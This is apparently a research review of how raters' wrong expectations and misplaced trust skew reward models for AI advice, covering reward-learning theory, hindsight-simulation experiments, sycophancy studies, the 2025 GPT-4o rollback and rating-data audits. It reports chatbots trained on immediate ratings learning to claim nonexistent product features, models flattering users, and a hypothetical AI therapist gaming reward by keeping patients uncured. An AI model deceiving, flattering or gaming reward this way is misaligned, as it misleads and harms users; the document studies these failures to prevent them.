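An unequal error also leaves the ranking unchanged if it is smaller than the real difference. In the example, the operation stays ahead as long as raters value life with a stoma above 0.88. If they value it at 0.90, the operation's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 and the probability that they prefer it falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The assistant would still learn to favour the operation, but less strongly than it should.

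Asking raters for more than a comparison does not necessarily reveal an error they share. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone cannot determine both the perceived quality of replies and how much it varies. A 60% preference for one reply could reflect a small lead with little variation or a large lead with a lot. The paper solves this by also asking raters whether each reply exceeds two fixed standards of quality, one lower and one higher. But a rater with a false picture of life with a stoma would rely on it for those questions too.

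A reward model can also pass the usual test of predicting ratings left out of its training, because those ratings contain the same mistake. Passing would not guarantee a sound reward even without a shared mistake. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) notes that a learned reward can predict unseen preferences almost perfectly by relying on features that only correlate with good outcomes in the training data, and then produce poor behaviour when a system is trained to maximise it.

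### Three ways to interpret a choice

A better method would separate what raters want from what they expect. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies when this is possible. In its setting, people compare partial trajectories, which are records of what an agent did over a limited time and where it ended up.

In their example, a robot should reach a treasure on a grid as quickly as possible, with a penalty of 1 per step. Path A takes one step and ends at the left edge. Path B takes two steps and ends elsewhere. Two people who want the same thing can prefer different paths because they have different beliefs about the grid. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A, while someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B.

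*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards within the record. Path A scores −1 and path B scores −2, so by this measure everyone should prefer A, whatever they believe about the grid. Partial return therefore cannot explain why a sensible person would choose B.

*Cumulative advantage*, from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available. The paper calls its negative "regret". This score does depend on people's beliefs, because they judge which action is best by what they expect to happen next. It fails when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose the grid doesn't wrap around, but a person thinks it does and chooses A. A learning system built with the correct grid, and on the assumption that the person knows it too, will infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge.

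*Bootstrapped return* adds the rewards within the record to the person's estimate of the value that will follow. The learning system estimates both the reward for each state and the future value the person expects from it. The system then represents the false belief about the grid as a high expected future value for the left edge, and still learns that the goal is the treasure.

The table gives Marklund and Van Roy's results on whether a system with unlimited data would recover people's goals. The result for people who choose by cumulative advantage depends on the assumption that the system knows how the environment really works.

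| People choose by | System assumes partial return | System assumes cumulative advantage | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The theorem behind the bootstrapped return makes two assumptions. The first is that a reward function can express the person's preferences between complete, infinitely long futures. The second is that the person imagines the future unfolding in a particular way, and prefers one record to another exactly when they would prefer the whole future that begins with the first to the one that begins with the second. The person may be wrong about how the future will unfold, but in the future they imagine, the long-run share of time spent in each state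 must not depend on the starting state.

Under these assumptions, some combination of rewards and expected future values reproduces all the person's choices, and the rewards in any such combination correctly express the person's preferences between complete futures. The condition about the long run can hold even for a permanent stoma, whose effects don't fade, if the rater imagines that both treatments eventually end in death.

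Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The learning system recovered the same goal from both, but it needed a lot of data for such a small grid. Reducing its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 took about 15,000 comparisons from each person.

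Learning was slower when the expected future counted for more relative to the rewards in the record. This is a bad sign for health advice, where almost all the value lies in the future. Learning was faster when both records ended in the same state, because the expectations then cancelled out.

### When raters see only one reply

A rater sees what the assistant wrote, but not what happens over the ten years that follow. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that developers of chat assistants treat each reply as a one-step task, with no weight on later events. They argue that this makes sense if the ratings already take the long-term consequences into account, since the assistant can then choose the reply with the highest score. But treating replies this way also leaves the assistant with no other source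 of foresight to correct the raters' mistakes.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a very similar case. People compare two single steps from the same starting state and choose by bootstrapped return, which is the reward for the starting state plus the future value they expect. The researchers prove that standard reward learning, given unlimited data that links all the states, recovers that expected future value plus a constant. The reward for the starting state is the same for both steps, so it cancels and leaves only people's expectations. In the stoma example, the reward model would learn the gap between 8.0 and 8.8, although the operation is actually worth 9.2.

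Replacing the standard method with the bootstrapped return would not solve this, because although the bootstrapped return has separate terms for rewards and expectations, each comparison of single replies depends only on their sum. A rater might score the operation at 8.0 because they share the patients' values and underestimate her future by 1.2. Another might predict her future perfectly and still think that life with a stoma is worth only 8.0. Both would have a 0.31 probability of preferring the reply that recommends the operation, and more comparisons of the same kind could not distinguish them.

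This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that people also compare longer records that show some of the consequences. To meet that assumption for health advice, raters would need to see what happened to patients after the conversation, as they do when giving hindsight ratings.

Even that might not be enough. In the treasure example, people are wrong about where the robot will go. A rater of health advice may correctly predict that the woman will have a stoma for life but be wrong about how it will feel. If a longer record shows only that she "has a stoma", the rater will still value those years at 0.80, and the learning system will treat that figure as part of the rater's goals.

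Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that defining people's goals in terms of states the system can observe is a strong assumption. For health advice, the records would have to show how patients felt, for example through mood ratings like those dialysis patients entered on handheld computers. Raters could then reward good moods directly instead of guessing which conditions produce them.

Confusing goals with expectations can do harm even when the expectations are right. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients often begin treatment by resisting a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for perhaps a minute, then gradually resist for longer. Raters may correctly favour a session with a short abstention because they expect it to lead to recovery. But if the reward model learns that short abstentions are good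 in themselves, the AI therapist could earn more reward by repeating them forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

The developer would probably notice and fix this failure, but would find it harder to notice an assistant that keeps reassuring someone after a break-up because raters expected reassurance to help the person move on.

### Raters' beliefs about what the model can do

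Raters also make predictions about the AI system itself. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly but much worse if it makes mistakes. A rater who overestimates how well the car drives will prefer the cliff road, and the car may learn to take it.

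Something similar could happen with advice. Suppose one reply gives the woman with cancer a full comparison of her treatments, and another asks about her priorities first and promises to compare the treatments afterwards. The second is better only if the assistant can handle the rest of the conversation well.

In Dandekar and colleagues' model, raters compare actions by how well they expect things to go if the trained system continues after each one. The best belief for a rater is therefore an accurate one about the system's future abilities, which may be far from perfect.

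They also work out how much a wrong belief can cost. Let δ be the difference between the rater's estimate of an action's value and the estimate that an accurate belief would give. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much each step counts relative to the one before. One such error then reduces the total value that the trained system achieves by at most:

δ / (1 − γ)

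With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5. The proof assumes that people compare single steps without random mistakes. It also assumes that the system learns a separate, fixed action for each situation and satisfies every preference. Language models don't meet these conditions, because what they learn about one situation affects how they behave in others.

The same formula applies to the stoma example, treated as a single decision with γ = 0. The rater's estimate is wrong by 1.2, so the loss is at most 1.2. The actual loss is 9.2 − 8.8 = 0.4.

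Dandekar and colleagues extend the formula to several errors by using only the largest one. This seems to hold only if the errors concern different situations. Suppose a rater values the operation at 8.0 when it is worth 9.2, and the alternative at 8.1 when it is worth 7.2. The larger error is 1.2, but choosing the alternative loses 2.0. When a rater undervalues one option and overvalues the other, the loss can be as large as the two errors combined.

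In a simulation, an agent was trained to cross a grid with cliffs while some of its moves were random. Simulated raters assumed various amounts of randomness. When the agent made no random moves, it scored 7.92 if raters knew this and 3.47 if they assumed a randomness of 0.5. When the true level was 0.5, it scored −7.36 if raters knew this and −8.45 if they assumed none. Accurate beliefs usually led to the best score, but at a true level of 0.1, the agent scored 3.11 if raters assumed no randomness and 1.47 if they knew the true level.

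Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about an AI system change people's preferences. They divided 259 participants into three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos of legal driving, in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

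After checks on attention and data quality, the researchers analysed 46 people in each group, using only answers that participants were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more likely to be the more cautious one, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

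This is direct evidence that changing people's expectations can change their preferences, which must happen for a mistaken forecast to affect training. It applies less directly to health advice, because the participants predicted a car's behaviour rather than a person's feelings. The video may also have made them more worried about road accidents in general.

### Modelling the rater's beliefs

A developer who knew what raters believed could use that knowledge to reinterpret their ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically. It starts from an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand looked as if it had grasped it. A developer who knew about this illusion could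 treat the approval as approval of grasping, which is what the evaluators thought they saw.

In their model, people give a weight to each feature of an outcome that they care about. Their rating is found by multiplying each weight by how much of that feature they believe is present, then adding the results. In the stoma example, suppose the only feature is years of well-being and a rater gives the operation a score of 8.0. If the developer knows that the rater expects 8.0 such years, each year must have a weight of 1. Patients' reports give 9.2 years, so the corrected score is 9.2.

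When raters care about several features, the developer may not be able to infer the weight of each one from their ratings. Suppose raters care about mood and independence, and believe that every treatment they read about harms both equally. The developer can then infer only the combined weight of the two. If stomas actually restrict independence but leave mood unchanged, the developer cannot calculate the right score. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when raters' beliefs vary enough across the examples to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

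Developers don't know raters' beliefs in such detail. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model of these beliefs can work if it is flexible enough to represent the true one, and they suggest building it from the internal concepts of a large AI model. They have not yet tested this in practice.

The developer's own beliefs about the world have to be accurate too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that when a learning system has inaccurate beliefs about a partly hidden situation, this adds an error to the learned reward, on top of the usual error from limited data. A developer who replaced raters' gloomy forecasts about recovery with overly cheerful ones would train the assistant on a different mistake.

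Another approach is to infer beliefs and values together from people's choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did this in a simple grid world, with a model that allowed for false beliefs and for giving in to temptation. The model's inferences resembled those of people who saw the same choices. But a small number of choices was often consistent with several different sets of preferences.

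Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that more data alone would not make it possible to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. They model behaviour as the product of the person's goals and a "planner", meaning everything that turns goals into actions, including mistakes. Any set of goals can explain any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are at least as simple as the sensible one.

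A rater who prefers the reply against the operation may want the woman to live well but underestimate how good life with a stoma would be, or may foresee her life correctly and place a lower value on it. In principle, the rater could even want her to do badly and be consistently wrong about how to bring that about. We dismiss this last explanation because we assume that people usually mean well and are fairly competent at getting what they want, which we cannot prove from the ratings alone.

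General assumptions about human nature can't show which of the first two explanations is right. The developer could ask raters what they expect the woman's life to be like and compare their answers with patients' reports. This would check a rater's prediction that she will be miserable most days, whereas a rater who expects her to be in good spirits and still advises against the operation probably has different values.

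## Experiments that compare immediate ratings of AI advice with later outcomes

Researchers can test whether immediate ratings of an assistant's advice are misleading by comparing them with how people later fare. Few studies have done this. Liang and colleagues did it with a shopping chatbot, where the outcome is clear within minutes, and Luettgau and colleagues followed people with personal problems for two to three weeks. Several other experiments measured only immediate judgements, but they help explain what raises or lowers those judgements.

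A rating can be too high for reasons other than a mistaken affective forecast. The rater may have trusted a false claim the assistant made, or may have enjoyed the assistant's agreement without thinking about the future. These causes need different remedies. Showing raters how people with stomas actually feel could correct a mistaken forecast, but it would not stop an assistant from flattering users or giving them false information.

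### Why training on predictions rewards rosy ones

Liang and colleagues consider a user who talks to an assistant, makes a decision and then lives with the result. The user's utility is the sum of the rewards that follow the conversation:

utility = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is how good things are for the user at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on. As before, γ is the discount factor.

When the conversation ends, the user can only estimate this sum, and the estimate depends on what the user now believes. Let V(s) be the utility the user can expect from acting on the conversation if the true situation is s. Liang and colleagues' two central definitions then amount to:

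foresight value = the sum of b(s) × V(s) over all situations s

hindsight value = the sum of p(s) × V(s) over all situations s

After the conversation, the user believes the situation is s with probability b(s). In a separate simulation of the world, this probability is p(s), and the developer can keep the assistant's messages out of that simulation. Both formulas use the same user goals and decision, and differ only in that the assistant's messages can change b(s) but not p(s).

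Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop's only television lacks it. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the shop's chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing and the value is 0. If it hints that the television has 8K, and the customer becomes 60% sure and buys it, the foresight value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. If it says outright that the television has 8K, and the customer becomes 90% sure and buys it, the foresight value rises to 0.8. An accurate simulation would give a hindsight value of −1 for either purchase.

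Training on immediate ratings would therefore favour the outright lie most, then the hint, and the honest answer least. This would happen even if the assistant did not intend to deceive, because training makes any kind of message that earns high ratings more common.

In the stoma case, this incentive could add to the effect of raters' pessimism or offset it. Raters who expect a miserable life with a stoma will mark down a reply that recommends the operation. Training could then teach the assistant to oversell either treatment. It might recommend the alternative and play down the risk that the cancer returns, or recommend the operation and promise that the woman will hardly notice the bag.

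### Training a shop assistant with and without hindsight

Liang and colleagues' remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. They tested it mainly in a simulated shop, where training worked as follows:

1. The researchers generated three products in a category such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer could not.
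2. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer with a particular requirement. It questioned the chatbot, reasoned about the answers, and bought one of the products or none.
3. In the hindsight version, the larger model then simulated the outcome, such as the customer finding out whether the product met the requirement. Ordinary training skipped this step.
4. The simulated customer compared two such encounters and chose the better one.
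5. The researchers trained the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices, either through a reward model or directly.

To check the results, the researchers calculated a "true utility" for each encounter. The utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product did not meet the customer's requirement. If the product was suitable, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so overpaying lowered the score.

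Under ordinary training, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim features that the products did not have. When training used hindsight, satisfaction and true utility rose together. The researchers found the same contrast with chatbots that recommended restaurants or university courses.

Hindsight training on the shopping task also improved the models' scores on unrelated tests, though only slightly for sycophancy. On a benchmark of truthfulness and safety, the average score for avoiding made-up statements was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.50 after hindsight training. A measure of sycophancy was 0.685 before training, 0.700 after ordinary training and 0.667 after hindsight training.

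### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use the trained chatbots. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used a chatbot from ordinary training and ten used one from hindsight training. Participants received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They immediately rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. To measure regret, the researchers asked buyers whether they wanted to keep the product or return it.

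| Average result | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

One chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer who saw only the immediate ratings would think the two chatbots equally good, because the 0.05 difference in ratings could easily be chance.

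People who gave the hindsight-trained chatbot higher immediate ratings tended to have higher true utility, but the researchers found no significant relationship among people who used the other chatbot. This suggests that immediate ratings can be a reasonable guide to outcomes when the assistant is honest, and that training an assistant on these ratings can make them less reliable.

The experiment is strong evidence of misplaced trust, since participants gave high ratings because they believed false statements about the products. It provides no evidence that people mispredict their feelings. Participants correctly expected to be unhappy with a product that failed the requirement, and their only mistake was about whether the product would fail it.

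Several features of the study limit what it can show about health or life advice. The training feedback came from a language model rather than people. The outcome was whether a product met a requirement that the researchers had set, and participants learned it within the same session. They did not take a product home or report how they felt a month later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may be inadequate when consequences unfold in stages over a long time, as they do after an operation.

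The simulated outcomes may also contain human raters' mistakes, because the model that produces them was trained on human writing. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no incentive to mislead, because the assistant's messages cannot influence it. They are right, but such a simulation can still reward the wrong advice. If it gave the television a 60% chance of having 8K, buying it would score 0.2, more than an honest answer. A simulation based on how people imagine life with a stoma, rather than how patients experience it, would favour the alternative to the operation, just as mistaken raters would.

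### Two to three weeks after asking for advice

Luettgau and colleagues measured how people felt after getting advice on their own problems. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, each of the 2,302 participants chose to focus on health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups.

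In eight groups, participants discussed their problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. GPT-4o's instructions differed in how much they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether they included the participant's details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, chatted with GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. About 95% of all participants came back two to three weeks later.

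At that point, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The control figure is high because GPT-4o also made suggestions in the conversations about hobbies. Giving the model personal information raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two variations made no clear difference.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms and life satisfaction into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 points less favourable in the advice groups than in the control group. The researchers think chatting about a hobby gave the control group a brief lift. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. When asked whether the advice they had followed made them feel better, the advice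 and control groups gave similar answers.

People who followed the advice reported better well-being at the follow-up than people who didn't, by 0.11 points, but the advice may not have caused the difference. A gap of 0.05 had already appeared straight after the conversation, before anyone could have acted on the advice, and people who followed suggestions about hobbies showed the same pattern. Those who follow advice may be more motivated to begin with, or more inclined to give answers they think the researchers want.

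Average scores could hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had clearly worsened. This happened to about 6–8% of each group, with no sign that advice made it more likely.

The trial does not show that AI advice is useless, because everyone talked to an AI and the researchers could not compare advice with no conversation. Most problems were also fairly mild, each person had only one conversation, and a filter blocked potentially harmful replies. Two to three weeks is too short for many decisions about health or work to show their effects. For example, someone who applied for a better job may still be waiting for an interview.

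### What people's ratings predicted

Right after the conversation, participants in the advice groups rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to them and to others, and whether they intended to follow it. Luettgau and colleagues tested whether these ratings predicted which participants later reported following the advice.

Intention was by far the best predictor of whether someone followed the advice. Each extra point of intention roughly doubled the odds, and each extra point of surprise raised them by about 14%. The ratings of concreteness, safety and value did not clearly improve the prediction.

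The value ratings may still have been informative. The researchers put all the ratings into one statistical model, and people who found advice valuable probably also intended to follow it, so intention may have accounted for any effect of perceived value.

The trial tested one of the four predictions in a rating of advice, the one about what the user will do, and users predicted their own behaviour fairly well. We don't yet know whether their ratings also predicted how they would feel, because Luettgau and colleagues compared the ratings with whether users followed the advice, not with their later well-being. They collected both ratings and later well-being from about 2,190 people, so researchers could test this with a new analysis of the existing data.

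Until someone does that analysis, the trial provides no evidence that people mispredict their feelings. Participants never said how they expected to feel in three weeks. The trial does show considerable trust, since people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice. But the advice was rarely harmful, so that trust was not clearly misplaced. Flattery may also make people more likely to follow advice. In an exploratory analysis, they did so more often after conversations in which GPT-4o flattered them more. However, the researchers did not vary the flattery, and people who invite compliments may differ in other ways.

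### Asking professionals to think ahead

If raters usually judge advice by its immediate appeal, they might judge it differently when asked directly about its long-term effects. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, tried this with 161 people who give advice in their work, including teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and human resources staff. The researchers call these participants experts but acknowledge that the term may not be technically accurate, since they recruited them online by job title.

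The advice answered 50 Reddit posts by people struggling with self-discipline. For each post, the raters compared four replies without knowing which was which: the most popular human reply, another popular human reply, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They first ranked the replies by overall effectiveness. They then imagined that the person followed the advice consistently for the next few months, and ranked the replies again by long-run benefit.

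The raters ranked both models' replies above the human ones for overall effectiveness, and by a wider margin for long-run benefit. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked equally for overall effectiveness. GPT-4o ranked higher than GPT-5 for long-run benefit, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Changing the question had a more visible effect in a follow-up with 49 raters, who compared edited versions of human and GPT-4o replies. Human replies polished by a language model came first for overall effectiveness, but polished GPT-4o replies came first when raters thought about the long run. A developer could therefore train a different assistant from the same raters and replies by changing the question.

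But nobody followed the advice, so the experiment cannot show which ranking was right. The long-run ranking is itself a forecast, and it may be more affected by the raters' mistaken expectations than the overall ranking is. The question was also confusing because it told raters to assume that the person would follow the advice consistently, but then to consider how feasible and motivating the advice was, which matters mainly if the person might give up.

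Length could also explain some of the models' advantage. For the 25 posts in the follow-up, the original GPT-4o replies averaged 191 words, compared with 113 for the top human replies. Raters may have assumed that longer, tidier answers gave better advice.

The experiment therefore supports none of the three explanations directly. It shows only that raters' forecasts of benefit differ somewhat from their overall judgements. To learn whether the forecasts were accurate, the researchers would have needed to give the replies to people with the same problems and check on them a few months later.

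### Advice that takes the user's side

Users who rate advice about their own quarrels have a personal reason to prefer an assistant that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how strong this preference is and how such an assistant affects users' plans in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or proposed to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

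Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real past conflict of their own with an AI model that either took their side or did not. The table shows the estimated effect of an endorsing reply, compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

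| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own past dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the endorsing replies more and were about 13% more willing to return to the same source in the first and third experiments. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones.

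These results show that people like agreement and probably also trust it too much. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the endorsing and critical models as equally objective. They may therefore have valued the endorsing reply as impartial confirmation of their view, and not just because it was pleasant to read. The experiments cannot separate these two reasons.

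These results could have occurred without a mistaken affective forecast. People who decide not to apologise may be underestimating how much they will miss a friend, but the researchers did not ask them to predict this and did not check later whether the friendships had suffered. They measured willingness to apologise by asking people what they intended to do, minutes after the conversation.

The size of the preference is also uncertain. The comparison reply disapproved of the user, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. The researchers had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. No outsider had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they also steered people towards fairly low-stakes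 conflicts to avoid distressing them.

The preference for agreement was at least as large among people who had only imagined a dispute as among people who had a real one. This matters for paid annotators because they often have to imagine being the user. An annotator who imagines being the man in the flat relationship may favour a reply that endorses whatever he already seems to want, whether or not leaving would make him happier.

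### User ratings of deployed assistants

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real conversations with Claude. Users approved more often of conversations that had moderate or severe potential to disempower them, for example by distorting their value judgements or actions, than of conversations in general.

Approval was lower in conversations with signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. These signs often included expressions of regret, so the researchers had partly selected the conversations for the users' unhappiness. This weakens the apparent parallel with the shop experiment, in which ratings were high before the consequences and low afterwards. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different advice. The analysis is consistent with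 both misplaced trust and a liking for agreement, and it cannot show how often either leads to harm.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people were using. The update added a reward signal based on users' immediate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was flattering users and reinforcing their anger and other negative emotions. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

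OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. The update also did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The episode is the clearest public case of users' ratings contributing to a worse assistant. Users' approval was part of the reward in training and later a reason to release the result. Because immediate ratings had helped cause the fault, a second round of them was unlikely to reveal it.

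OpenAI changed several things at once, so this was not a controlled experiment. The company thinks that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that memory made the problem worse in some cases. It has not published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the ratings. Of the three explanations, pleasure at agreement best fits OpenAI's account.

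### Satisfaction over a longer period

OpenAI concluded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", so it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Later ratings give the consequences of advice time to appear, but people's opinion of an assistant can also change for reasons unrelated to whether its advice worked.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how people's preferences develop. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI.

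This complicates the use of thumbs ratings, because most people who rate an assistant chose to use it. Their ratings may be more favourable than those of people who used it only because no friend or doctor was available. Bad advice may also do the most harm to people with no alternative.

Talking to the AI made participants more willing to choose an AI again, including those who had originally wanted a person. Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. A developer who measured satisfaction after a month of such conversations might mistake this growing preference for evidence that the advice had helped.

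*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Some talked to a model that had personal information about them, and the others to one that had none. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did. The research questions covered people's closeness to the AI, their reliance on it and what they disclosed to it, but not whether the advice had improved anyone's relationships.

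Long-term satisfaction with an assistant is a poor substitute for later well-being. In their trial, Luettgau and colleagues asked people about their mood, sleep and anxiety as well as their opinion of the advice. Without the questions about well-being, they could have reported that most people followed the advice and that those who did thought it had helped, but they would have missed that chatting about hobbies had the same effect on well-being.

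## Audits of rating data and of trained models

Following people for weeks after they receive advice is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for errors in the large sets of ratings developers already hold and in trained models, which anyone can question. Preference data doesn't record what the rater expected to happen to the user, or what did happen. An audit of this data can therefore find raters who contradict themselves or each other, but it can't directly show that a rater's prediction was wrong.

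### Answers made up on the spot

People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and suspect they are common in preference data. They distinguish non-attitudes from genuine preferences and from constructed preferences, which a rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out in the question.

An auditor can look for made-up answers by repeating or rewording questions, changing the order of the replies, or comparing a rater's answers to different items that involve the same value.

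Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these checks to two public datasets. In PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same routine chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, based on their own reading.

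In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered rewordings of the same request. An annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the annotators as a group also rated the first wording about 15 points more harmful, so annotators may have noticed a real difference that the researchers missed.

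### How much inconsistent raters change the result

To estimate the consequences, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms annotator an inconsistency score. They measured how much the annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided this by the variation expected across the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those the annotator had rated. A score near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary about as much within a theme as they do across randomly chosen prompts.

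The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by an average of 13.19 points out of 100. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 13.19 points as the shift in the average when developers filter out inconsistent annotators.

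Filtering flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Developers often have only a few ratings per prompt, so the researchers simulated panels of five annotators. Panels of only the more consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 prompts, and panels of only the less consistent annotators did so on 11.

These results show that the choice of raters can change the labels, but they are weaker evidence that the less consistent raters were unreliable. The inconsistency score may partly measure leniency. If an annotator rates every prompt about self-harm as extremely harmful, their ratings will vary little within that theme. An annotator who rates a request for methods as more harmful than a question about avoiding risks will look more inconsistent and more lenient, although those ratings may be better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open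 whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Why a consistent mistake passes these checks

These checks compare raters with themselves, so they miss a firmly held mistake, and comparing raters with each other misses a shared error.

Removing inconsistent raters could strengthen the effect of a mistaken prediction on the data. Suppose that 50 out of 100 raters believe that a stoma ruins a life and choose the reply that dwells on permanent loss. Another 20 know people who live well with a stoma and choose the other reply. The remaining 30 guess, and their votes split evenly. The reply about permanent loss then gets 50 + 15 = 65% of the votes. If the developer removes the 30 who guess, that reply's share rises to 50 out of 70, or 71%.

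Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment rather than what helps them over time. Their analyses don't test this, because neither dataset records what happened to anyone afterwards.

Even a clear preference for replies that dwell on permanent loss would be hard to interpret, because raters might prefer those replies for being longer or more confident. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews evidence that ratings reward qualities other than the ones raters are supposed to judge. People overestimate how factual assertive replies are, and models trained or prompted to imitate human ratings favour longer replies.

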